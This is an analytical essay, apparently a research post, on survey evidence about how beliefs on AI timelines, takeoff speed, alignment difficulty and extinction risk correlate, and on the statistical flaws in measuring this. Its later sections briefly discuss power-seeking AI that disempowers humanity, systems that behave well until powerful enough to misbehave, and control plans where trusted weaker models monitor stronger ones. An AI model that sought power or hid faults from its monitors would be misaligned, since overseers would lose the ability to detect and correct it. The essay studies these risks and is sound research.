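The forecasts for transformative AI come from a survey at the end of the tournament, reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The organizers defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any year before. Forecasting it therefore means predicting AI's consequences as well as its timing, and the two groups differed more on this forecast than on AGI. They seem to have disagreed more about what would happen if AI became very capable than about whether it would.

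This comparison rests on little data, since only five AI specialists answered the questions about Bostrom. The 12 to 15 experts of all kinds who answered them did give similar medians, though (45.5% for 2050 and 85% for 2100). Comparing the two groups' medians also can't show whether the people with the shortest timelines were the most worried about extinction. The forecasts did not determine the groups' priorities, since both thought AI deserved more resources.

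Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, while the public said 2037. The experts are a different group from those in the 2022 tournament, and the question is much narrower. Still, if long timelines explain the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, those estimates should have risen since then.

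### The pace of AI and its economic effects

The XPT results hint that people disagree more about AI's consequences than about its pace. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea for the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours to complete.

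All respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

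The researchers used these answers to examine whether economists disagree about the economy because they disagree about AI progress. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that this is the reason, since people mostly share the same economics and differ over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of a set of forecasts among its sources.

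They began by pooling the economists' forecasts. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to the probabilities the economists gave, then picked an economist, then drew a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario. If Y is the growth rate and S is the scenario, the variance of the result has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first part is the average spread of growth rates within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Karger and colleagues then divided each part into the uncertainty each economist expressed and the disagreement between economists. The results for GDP growth in 2030 and labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in 2050 were as follows.

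| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

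Most of the variance is plain uncertainty. The second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and for GDP growth the second is about fifty times as large as the fourth.

A small example shows why disagreement about how likely the scenario is explains so little of the variance in forecasts. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.4% if AI progress is rapid and 2.4% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other gives it 25%. Their overall forecasts are 2.45% and 2.65%, 0.2 points apart. If both expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth instead of one, the same disagreement would put their forecasts two points apart and contribute a hundred times as much to the variance.

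Disagreement about the pace of AI progress leads to different forecasts only to the extent that people think pace affects the outcome. The median economist in the study forecast growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall, a small difference. The result may not hold for P(doom), because someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from very capable AI will give a very different P(doom) depending on when she expects it.

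Respondents described their full uncertainty only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall, so the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement within a scenario. That disagreement was large, with the middle half of economists giving the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for the rapid one. However, a rough calculation from the published medians and quartiles suggests that it accounts for only one or two percent of the variance in GDP forecasts, well short of 16.1%.

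It is less clear whether the researchers are right that the rest of the disagreement is about highly capable AI. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% probability. Going by the published standard deviations, about three-quarters of the variance within scenarios comes from those in which AI progress is slow or moderate. Economists could disagree about growth in those scenarios because they disagree about aging, trade or government policy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge another possible source of error, which is that two people who both imagine the rapid scenario may picture different capabilities, such as better or worse robots.

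In the same study, economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability tended to forecast slightly higher growth and lower labor force participation than the others, but the two sets of forecasts overlapped considerably. How fast an economist expects AI to improve is therefore a weak predictor of what she expects it to do to the economy. On average the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their median growth forecast for 2030 stayed close to recent rates. They cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Much of this resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's position, and many of the economists held these views while also expecting substantial technical progress.

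Policy preferences were also only loosely connected to the forecasts. The public's overall forecasts for growth and labor force participation differed only modestly from the economists', but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

### What the largest surveys measure

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that tracks expert opinion on AI. It started in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organizations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Participants answer a new set of questions every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years. Each question comes with rules for deciding who was right, and accurate forecasters earn more.

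Across the questions that let experts state their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual forecasters' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one expert predicts that AI will assist with 10% of working hours and another predicts 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between the forecasts and the variance within each are then both 100, so the split is even.

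The economists in the study by Karger and colleagues disagreed much less. More than 80% of the variance in their forecasts of GDP growth came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Many of LEAP's questions are about things with less history to base a forecast on. For example, a quarter of its experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

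The 49/51 split is not evidence about camps, because it is compatible with two rigid worldviews and with no worldviews at all. Shuffling the answers among the experts, separately for each question, would leave the split unchanged but remove every correlation between questions.

Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, from mathematics benchmarks to the use of AI at work, so answers to these questions would correlate somewhat in a sample that included both groups. But the different kinds of experts did not differ systematically from one another, so disagreement among experts must mostly come from something other than the kind of expert they are.

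LEAP's broadest question about pace is also poorly suited to correlating with P(doom), because experts were forecasting other people's judgments, which may differ from their own expectations. They forecast the share of panelists who would describe the state of AI in 2030 as matching the rapid scenario, and the average expert's figure was 23%. The first version of the working paper presented this as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. FRI corrected the wording after criticism, as noted in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

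The other large source is AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers and used several versions of the question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version, which asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave much higher figures, but these two numbers don't show whether that minority also expected AI to arrive sooner.

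Any such correlation would depend on the wording of the question about arrival. In the same survey, participants gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. These answers are almost seventy years apart, even though the two questions sound nearly equivalent.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 round of a survey series that asks when AI will reach human level, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences will be. With individual responses from people who answered all three questions, one could estimate correlations that no smaller study can supply, including whether researchers who expect faster progress also expect worse outcomes. The totals for each question, like LEAP's 49/51 split, don't show which answers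 go together.

Murphy and colleagues mention one survey that did relate answers to each other. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' views on AI safety and governance were associated with whether they thought human-level machine intelligence was inevitable. Inevitability is different from timing, since something can be inevitable but a century away.

### The pairs that researchers have hardly measured

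The four main cruxes are timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and institutional competence, which make six pairs. Researchers have hardly measured whether the beliefs in any of these pairs go together. Field's survey includes a statement about timelines, that AGI is too far away to worry about, and statements about control, which relate to alignment difficulty. The summit's correlation is between timelines and P(doom), which is not itself a crux.

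The most serious omission is probably how beliefs about takeoff speed relate to beliefs about alignment difficulty. Both MIRI's case for expecting catastrophe and much of the optimistic case depend on a link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Neither Field nor the summit organizers asked about takeoff speed. The scenarios in Karger and colleagues' study describe how capable AI will be in 2030, which is closer to a timeline, since someone could expect slow progress until 2030 and a very fast takeoff in 2040.

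The summit organizers did not ask guests for a numerical estimate of alignment difficulty either, although the guests disagreed about it in memos for the event. Some wrote that alignment might be solvable and that developers had already dealt with many of the worrying signs in current models. Others thought that current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. With one more question, the organizers could have checked whether the first group also gave later AGI dates or a lower P(doom).

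Researchers have asked even less about whether people think institutions are competent. None of Field's nine statements is about governments or about whether companies would act on a warning. The summit guests ranked advocacy and policy work among the areas most in need of money, but someone might want to fund policy work either because they trust governments to listen or because they think governments are badly unprepared.

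The nearest thing to evidence on how beliefs about takeoff and institutions go together is the comments that respondents wrote for Karger and colleagues. Many in every group thought that rapid AI progress would make governments more likely to adopt large social programs in the long run. Some economists added that measures such as retraining might not keep up with automation. A person could hold both views, but the first suggests that institutions would adapt and the second that they might not adapt fast enough.

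## How measurement can create or hide clustering

The few published correlations between beliefs about AI come mostly from small or self-selected groups. Some measurement flaws make beliefs look more tightly clustered than they are, while others hide clusters that exist. Researchers can often work out in which direction a flaw biases the result, even when they can't tell by how much.

### Small samples and many comparisons

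The correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and P(doom) at the February 2026 summit comes from 59 people. Another 59 people drawn from the same population would have produced a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of random samples. For a correlation r from n people, the usual method first converts r to

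z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is −0.255 and the standard error is 1/√56, or 0.134. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.517 to 0.007, and converting these values back into correlations gives −0.48 to 0.01.

The interval just includes zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship, but also with one nearly twice as strong as the one observed. With answers from 400 guests and the same correlation, the interval would have run from −0.34 to −0.16.

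Chance can make a measured correlation too strong or too weak, but selective reporting makes published correlations too strong. With 59 people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.26 to be statistically significant. If researchers publish only significant results, every correlation they publish from samples of this size will be at least that strong, even where the true correlation is 0.1. The summit organizers published their correlation although it was slightly too weak to be significant.

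Testing many pairs of beliefs at once also produces false links. Field's nine statements and the question about desired timelines make 45 pairs. If all the answers were unrelated, a 5% significance test would still flag two or three pairs on average, and the chance of at least one false link would be around 90%. But fewer than 1% of unrelated pairs would reach Field's threshold of 0.25 in a sample of 111, so we should expect less than one false link on average. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the network as a whole, though any single link near the threshold could still be a fluke.

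The summit result on funding for work on AI takeover is more exposed to this problem because the organizers split the guests by timeline after the overall average had surprised them. Anyone explaining a surprising average can try several splits, and one may look convincing by chance, so this result needs a fresh sample to confirm it.

### Who answers the survey

Suppose a population contains 100 people with each combination of two beliefs: that advanced AI will come soon or late, and that the danger is high or low. A survey taken at a meeting about AI risk might miss everyone who says "late" and "low", since they have little reason to attend. Among the 200 people left who say "soon", half say the danger is high. Among the 100 left who say "late", all do. Excluding the "late" and "low" group has changed the correlation between "soon" and "high" from 0 to −0.5, even though everyone's beliefs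 are the same as before.

Statisticians call this collider bias, because two separate causes (expecting AI soon and expecting danger) both make a person more likely to be in the sample. The correlation it creates is the opposite of the usual one, in which short timelines go with a high P(doom).

Collider bias can therefore hide the usual link between answering "soon" and answering "high". Suppose 150 people say "soon" and "high", 150 say "late" and "low", and 50 hold each of the other two combinations. The correlation between "soon" and "high" is 0.5. If a survey reaches only 15 of the "late" and "low" group but everyone else, 75% of those who say "soon" and 77% of those who say "late" will call the danger high, and the correlation nearly disappears. The summit's guest list probably had a similar gap, which is a reason to suspect that −0.25 understates the link among AI experts generally.

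Organizers who recruit debaters from both extremes make beliefs look more closely linked than they are. If a debate includes only people who expect advanced AI soon and consider the risk high, and people who expect it late and consider the risk low, the two beliefs will correlate perfectly among the speakers, even if they are only loosely connected among people in general.

Pooling two different groups can also create a correlation. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to both AGI by 2050 and AI-caused extinction. If a researcher pooled the two groups, the answers would tend to correlate even if they were unrelated within each group. The groups differed in more than expertise. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup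 and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters.

A sample can be skewed without distorting the relationship between beliefs. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts considered what would happen if researchers who were concerned about risk were three times as likely to answer its survey. The true share who saw a 10% risk would then be about 20%, rather than the 40% in the results. The commenter thought such a large effect was implausible, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. But even with a threefold effect, if concern alone determined who replied, the concerned researchers in the sample would have the same mix of timelines as concerned researchers in general.

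The correlation coefficient can still change, because it depends on how much people's answers vary. Range restriction means that a sample covers only part of the range of opinion, and it usually shrinks correlations. If the correlation in the whole population is r, and the standard deviation of one answer in the sample is a fraction u of its value in the population, the sample correlation will be

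r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is −0.5 in the population and AGI dates vary only a third as much in the sample, the formula gives a correlation of −0.19 in the sample. It assumes that a one-year difference in timelines goes with the same difference in P(doom) throughout the range, which may be wrong for people who expect AGI many decades from now.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme case. After an event on AI risk at Harvard University in March 2026, 96% of the 89 participants agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. If a second yes/no question split these people in half, the two answers would correlate at only 0.20, even if everyone who disagreed with the statement about AI risk gave the same answer to the second question.

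### Unreliable answers

People asked twice for a P(doom) may give 10% in March and 20% in April without having learned anything. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects stable differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same question twice and correlating the two sets of answers. Low reliability weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation:

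observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second).

If AGI dates have a reliability of 0.7 and P(doom) has a reliability of 0.6, the square root of their product is 0.65. A true correlation of −0.5 would then appear as −0.32, and a perfect negative one as −0.65. Correcting the summit's −0.25 with the same reliabilities gives −0.39. The correction also widens the confidence interval, to between −0.73 and 0.01, so it doesn't make the evidence more conclusive.

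Nobody seems to have published reliabilities for the main AI cruxes, but a method for measuring them exists. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people a series of seven surveys. Each person answered the same two sets of six forecasting questions in the first and fifth surveys, but in a different format the second time, so a changed answer could reflect either the format or an unsteady opinion.

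The attenuation formula assumes that errors in the two answers are unrelated, but a temporary mood can affect both. Someone who has just read an alarming article may give an earlier AGI date and a higher P(doom) than she would have given a week later, which inflates the correlation. Asking the two questions on different days would reduce the problem.

### Statements that repeat each other

A survey can produce a cluster by asking about one belief several times. Suppose three statements about danger correlate with one another at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.1 with a question about timelines. The average across all six pairs is 0.4, which looks like a worldview, but beliefs about danger and timelines are only weakly related. Adding a fourth statement about danger with the same correlations would raise the average to 0.46, even though that relationship hadn't changed.

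Field's two statements about catastrophic risks partly restate each other. The statements that AIs will be tools without goals and that people can always turn them off do not, so a correlation between those two is better evidence of clustering.

Another weakness of agree/disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. This tendency strengthens the correlation between statements that point the same way and weakens the negative correlation between opposing ones. Some of the respondents who agreed with both of Field's statements about catastrophic risks probably held a moderate view, but others may just have tended to agree with any statement.

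### Probabilities and odds

Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile of forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. With forecasts this far apart, the correlation depends heavily on the scale. The table illustrates this with four invented forecasters, and its last column gives log odds, the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

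| Forecaster | AGI date | P(doom) | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2060 | 0.0001% | −6.0 |
| B | 2050 | 0.01% | −4.0 |
| C | 2030 | 1% | −2.0 |
| D | 2040 | 40% | −0.2 |

The correlation between AGI dates and P(doom) is −0.28 with raw probabilities and −0.81 with log odds. On the raw scale, the P(doom) answers from respondents A, B and C are practically identical, so the correlation depends almost entirely on D. On the log scale, the differences between A, B and C affect the correlation much more, which is a problem if A and B both meant "very unlikely" and picked the number of zeros more or less at random. An answer of exactly zero has no log odds, so the analyst has to drop it or replace it with an arbitrary small number.

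In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that whether to compare forecasts as ratios or in percentage points depends on what the forecasts are for. Ratios matter for calculating expected damage, because a probability ten times higher makes the expected damage ten times greater. Percentage points matter more to a government that wants to keep a risk below 5%. The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed more about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity than about extinction when the gap is measured in percentage points, but more about extinction when it is measured as a ratio.

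A rank correlation is a useful check for clustering. It uses only the order of the answers, so it is the same for probabilities and log odds, and it can include answers of zero. In the example, it is −0.8.

People's habits with numbers can also create correlations between answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. They may have believed the world is fragile, but the same pattern would appear if some people wrote 1% for any unlikely event while others wrote 0.001%.

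### How the question is worded

The same institute found that wording can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. When it asked members of the public for percentages, the median answer was 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. It then showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to fill in a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

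The institute changed both the format and the examples, so this result alone cannot show which mattered more. 80,000 Hours gives a clue from a follow-up: when the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number on the new list. Karger thinks they may have been poorly calibrated or trying to say that the risk was very low. If several questions come with the same list, people who always choose the lowest number will make the answers correlate, whatever the questions are about.

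At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this experiment on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee guessed in a comment that both groups would be less affected, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That sounds plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still multiply or divide an estimate by 600.

Examples may also improve people's answers. During the interview, the host guessed that fewer than one in a million Americans die from a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Other experiments show that wording can also change the spread of answers. In *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, students judged how likely they were to have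 answered general-knowledge questions correctly. Asking how many out of 100 similar questions they would get right produced lower and less scattered answers than asking for a probability. Less scatter could weaken a correlation by narrowing the range of answers, or strengthen it if the scatter was mostly noise.

Other wording problems are harder to spot. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would call AI progress rapid in 2030. Their average answer was 23%, which the first version of LEAP's report presented as the chance of rapid progress.

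The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two differ. Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" should be

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

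LEAP actually asked about a different quantity, the share of panelists. Suppose the expert expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Her best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the organizers penalize the square of her error, as titotal says they did, she should give the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is 36%. If they penalized the absolute size of the error, she should say 20%, the more likely outcome. Under the squared-error rule, an expert who had the same expectations about the panel but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance.

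Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others tried to predict what the panel would say. This mixture adds noise, which would weaken any correlation with, say, P(doom). But titotal counts two more questions in the same report about what percentage of the panel will say something. Answers to all three could correlate with each other because they depend on how much a person trusts the panel.

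LEAP's researchers asked in this way because they want to reward accuracy. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' votes. Karger added that a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about his colleagues. titotal replied that two people could both answer 50% for different reasons, one because she is unsure about AI and the other because he thinks the panel will answer at random. But titotal agreed with the researchers that the problem concerned one question out of 18 and did not undermine the rest of the report.

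### Different meanings of AGI and doom

When people mean different things by "AGI", a correlation can even change direction. Suppose two experts both expect AI that can do office work by 2030, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and AI that outperforms the best scientists by 2045, with a 20% risk. A survey asks them when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. One expert has the office-work AI in mind and answers 2030 and 5%, while the other has the scientist-level AI in mind and answers 2045 and 20%. In their answers, the later date goes with the greater danger, which is the reverse of the usual correlation, even though the experts agree on every forecast.

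A written definition helps but doesn't remove the problem. One summit guest said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the organizers' definition of AGI had covered only computer jobs. Guests also interpreted "permanent human disempowerment" differently. One did not count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. If these differences in interpretation are unrelated to people's timelines, they mostly add noise and weaken the correlation.

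### A better survey

A survey designed to measure clustering should invite random samples from lists of people, such as conference authors, AI company staff, policy researchers and economists. With 400 replies from each of these four groups, the 95% interval around a correlation near zero would be about ±0.10 within a group and ±0.05 overall. At the 10% response rate that Field obtained, this would take 16,000 invitations, which is a lot, but AI Impacts reached 2,778 researchers in 2023. The organizers should report correlations within each group and overall. They should also pay a random sample of nonrespondents to answer two short questions, about timing and danger, to find out whether one combination of beliefs was missing from the replies.

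The questionnaire should cover all four main cruxes, with two questions on each about different observable events. For timelines, the questions could be when AI will be able to do a month-long software project and when it will be able to run a laboratory. Every question should describe what the AI can do and avoid the word "AGI". Extinction and permanent loss of control need separate questions, with examples of what counts as each. Respondents should give their own forecasts first. If the organizers want answers they can score, they can then ask respondents separately to predict other people's answers.

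For each probability question, the organizers could separately randomize whether a respondent answers with a percentage or "1 in X", so that a shared format cannot produce a correlation. A few questions about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, would show how each person uses small numbers. Several hundred respondents should answer the main questions again a month later, so that the organizers can estimate how reliable the answers are and correct for the weakening of correlations by measurement error.

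Before collecting data, the organizers should list publicly the six correlations they will test, one for each pair of cruxes, and say how they will combine the two questions on each crux. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by six gives about 0.8% for each test and keeps the chance of finding any false link at or below 5%. They should report the results using raw probabilities, log odds and ranks, and release the anonymized individual answers so other researchers can check whether a cluster depends on one of these choices.

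## Which links between the beliefs are justified

Even a perfect survey would show only how strongly beliefs correlate. How strongly they should correlate depends on the arguments that connect them, and some of those arguments support a positive link while others support a negative one. In this section, a link between two cruxes is positive if the more worrying answers (early AI, fast takeoff, hard alignment and weak institutions) support each other.

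### Carlsmith's chain of premises

P(doom) is the easiest belief to link to the others, because the connection is arithmetic. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans to pursue objectives and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

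The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their median answers from May 2023 with Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
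| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
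| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

Each answer assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for the third premise, for instance, is the chance that alignment is much harder in a world where powerful systems are affordable and companies want to build them. That is why multiplying the answers gives the probability of the whole chain:

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If P(doom) is the product of the probabilities someone gives to six premises, raising one of them and leaving the rest alone raises P(doom). Across many people, P(doom) will therefore correlate with every premise, even if the premises have nothing to do with one another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the effect easy to calculate. If people's answers to the six premises are unrelated and the logarithms of those answers vary equally, the logarithm of P(doom) correlates with that of each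 premise at 1/√6, or about 0.41. A survey that finds a correlation of 0.4 between alignment difficulty and P(doom) therefore does not by itself show that people who accept one premise tend to accept the others.

The conditions also remove one reason for the premises to correlate. Someone who doubts that anyone can build such systems by 2070 does not need to lower her answer on alignment, because she answers the third premise on the supposition that somebody can. The superforecasters' answers show that high estimates on the early premises can go with low estimates on the later ones. Their first three answers multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, while their last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. As a group, they were more worried than he was that powerful AI would come and be hard to align, but far less worried about what would follow. Part of that difference is about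 ethics rather than forecasting, since Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely an ethical question.

The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians. A product of medians need not match the median of everyone's products, but some of the gap may come from what critics call the multi-stage fallacy. Suppose alignment proves hard in half of possible futures, and serious failures happen in exactly those futures. The chance of both is 50%. A forecaster who gives each 50% and multiplies gets 25%, because she forgot that her second estimate should assume alignment is hard. Nate Soares of MIRI makes this complaint about the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He works through a shorter version with three premises, answers 85%, 95% and 95%, and gets 77%. He thinks even this is a little too low,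 partly because he may have committed the fallacy himself.

When two events are dependent, a correlation between people's answers about them can be justified, but only if the survey asks about each event separately. In the example, people who think alignment is probably hard should also think serious failures are probable. If the survey instead asks how likely failures are *supposing alignment is hard*, everyone who accepts the connection should say 100%, however likely they think it is that alignment is hard.

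Evidence can also link premises by supporting more than one of them. Rapid progress in language models is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, and it shows companies that customers will pay for them, so it supports the first two premises. Whether it supports the third is less clear, because a model that understands instructions better may be easier to align but also better at hiding its faults. Most experts have seen the same published results, so evidence can explain why their answers differ only if some have seen more, perhaps by working with an unreleased model, or trust the evidence more than others do.

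### Timelines and takeoff

The most pessimistic camps pair early AI with a fast takeoff, but writers disagree about whether the two beliefs support each other. The post *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for a fixed difficulty of AGI, a gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner. If AGI needs 20 years of research at today's pace, a gradual takeoff could shorten that to 15, because useful AI would help along the way and might double the pace for the second half of the work. In a sudden takeoff, AI would be of little help until the end, so AGI would take the full 20 years.

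But nobody knows how difficult AGI is, and what people should infer about its difficulty depends on takeoff speed. If takeoff is gradual, AI should already be changing the economy by the time it is nearly at human level. Someone who expects this and sees little change may conclude that AGI would take 40 years of research, or 30 with the same help from AI. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can't conclude this, since AI might look unimpressive until shortly before AGI arrives, so she may keep her estimate of 20 years. The person who expects the slower takeoff then expects AGI later. This argument weakens as AI's economic effects grow, and the large AI companies' revenue has already exceeded the forecasts of people with short timelines.

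Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two more reasons in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) to pair early AI with a fast takeoff. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software can improve fastest and will probably be the first to be fully automated, so an early takeoff would probably rely on it. Second, if every small gain in intelligence takes a lot of time and money, AGI will come later and takeoff will be slower.

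However, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims that early AI makes a slow takeoff more likely because less of a compute overhang would have accumulated. A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use as soon as they found the right method. But if AGI came very soon, companies would not yet have spent all they could on computing and could scale up quickly afterwards. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

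The link between timelines and takeoff also depends on what people mean by "AGI". *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests that many people who are not very worried about extinction expect AGI within a few years and then almost no takeoff. It also says that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which is further from superintelligence, so they expect a longer takeoff. Among people who use the same definition, the arguments on balance support a weak positive link between the length of timelines and the length of takeoff, but the correlation could easily be negative in a survey that leaves the term undefined.

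### Alignment difficulty, takeoff and timelines

The case for linking takeoff speed to alignment difficulty is stronger. Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control use weaker, already trusted systems to train, monitor and constrain stronger ones. Forethought expects these plans to work less well if capabilities rise quickly, because the trusted systems would fall too far behind. Developers would also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes before systems can do much harm.

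A slow takeoff helps only with problems that people can detect in time. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, as MIRI fears, ten years of observing weaker systems may not reveal the fault. So a person who expects a slow takeoff can still consistently believe that alignment is very hard. The link between expecting a slow takeoff and expecting alignment to be easier is moderately strong, and it is stronger for people who expect most faults to be visible.

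Timelines have much less to do with alignment difficulty. They affect whether researchers will solve the problem in time, but a shorter deadline doesn't make the problem itself harder. Answers to a survey question about whether alignment will be solved before AGI arrives therefore depend on beliefs about timelines as well as difficulty.

Early AI and hard alignment could still be connected through fast takeoff, but indirect links weaken quickly. Suppose early AI correlates with fast takeoff at 0.4, and fast takeoff correlates with hard alignment at 0.4. If there is no other connection, early AI will correlate with hard alignment at only 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4).

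But short timelines may also be a reason to be somewhat more optimistic about alignment, other things being equal. Developers train current models on human text, which gives the models a detailed picture of what people value. Forethought contrasts this with a hypothetical system that learned only by winning strategy games, and suggests that the current approach may be unusually safe. If superintelligence arrives soon, it will probably come from this approach.

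Hard alignment might also delay AI, because companies can't sell systems that ignore their customers. But a misaligned system can still look attractive enough to deploy (Carlsmith's third premise), so this delay may not happen. Together, these considerations leave the link between AI arriving soon and alignment being hard close to zero, and it could be positive or negative, so anyone who thinks the two beliefs go together needs a further argument.

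### How timing affects the risk

The usual argument for connecting early AI with a high P(doom) is that early AI leaves less time for safety work. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Someone who accepts these guesses should put the risk at about 40% if they expect superintelligence in 2032, or 30% if they expect it in 2042.

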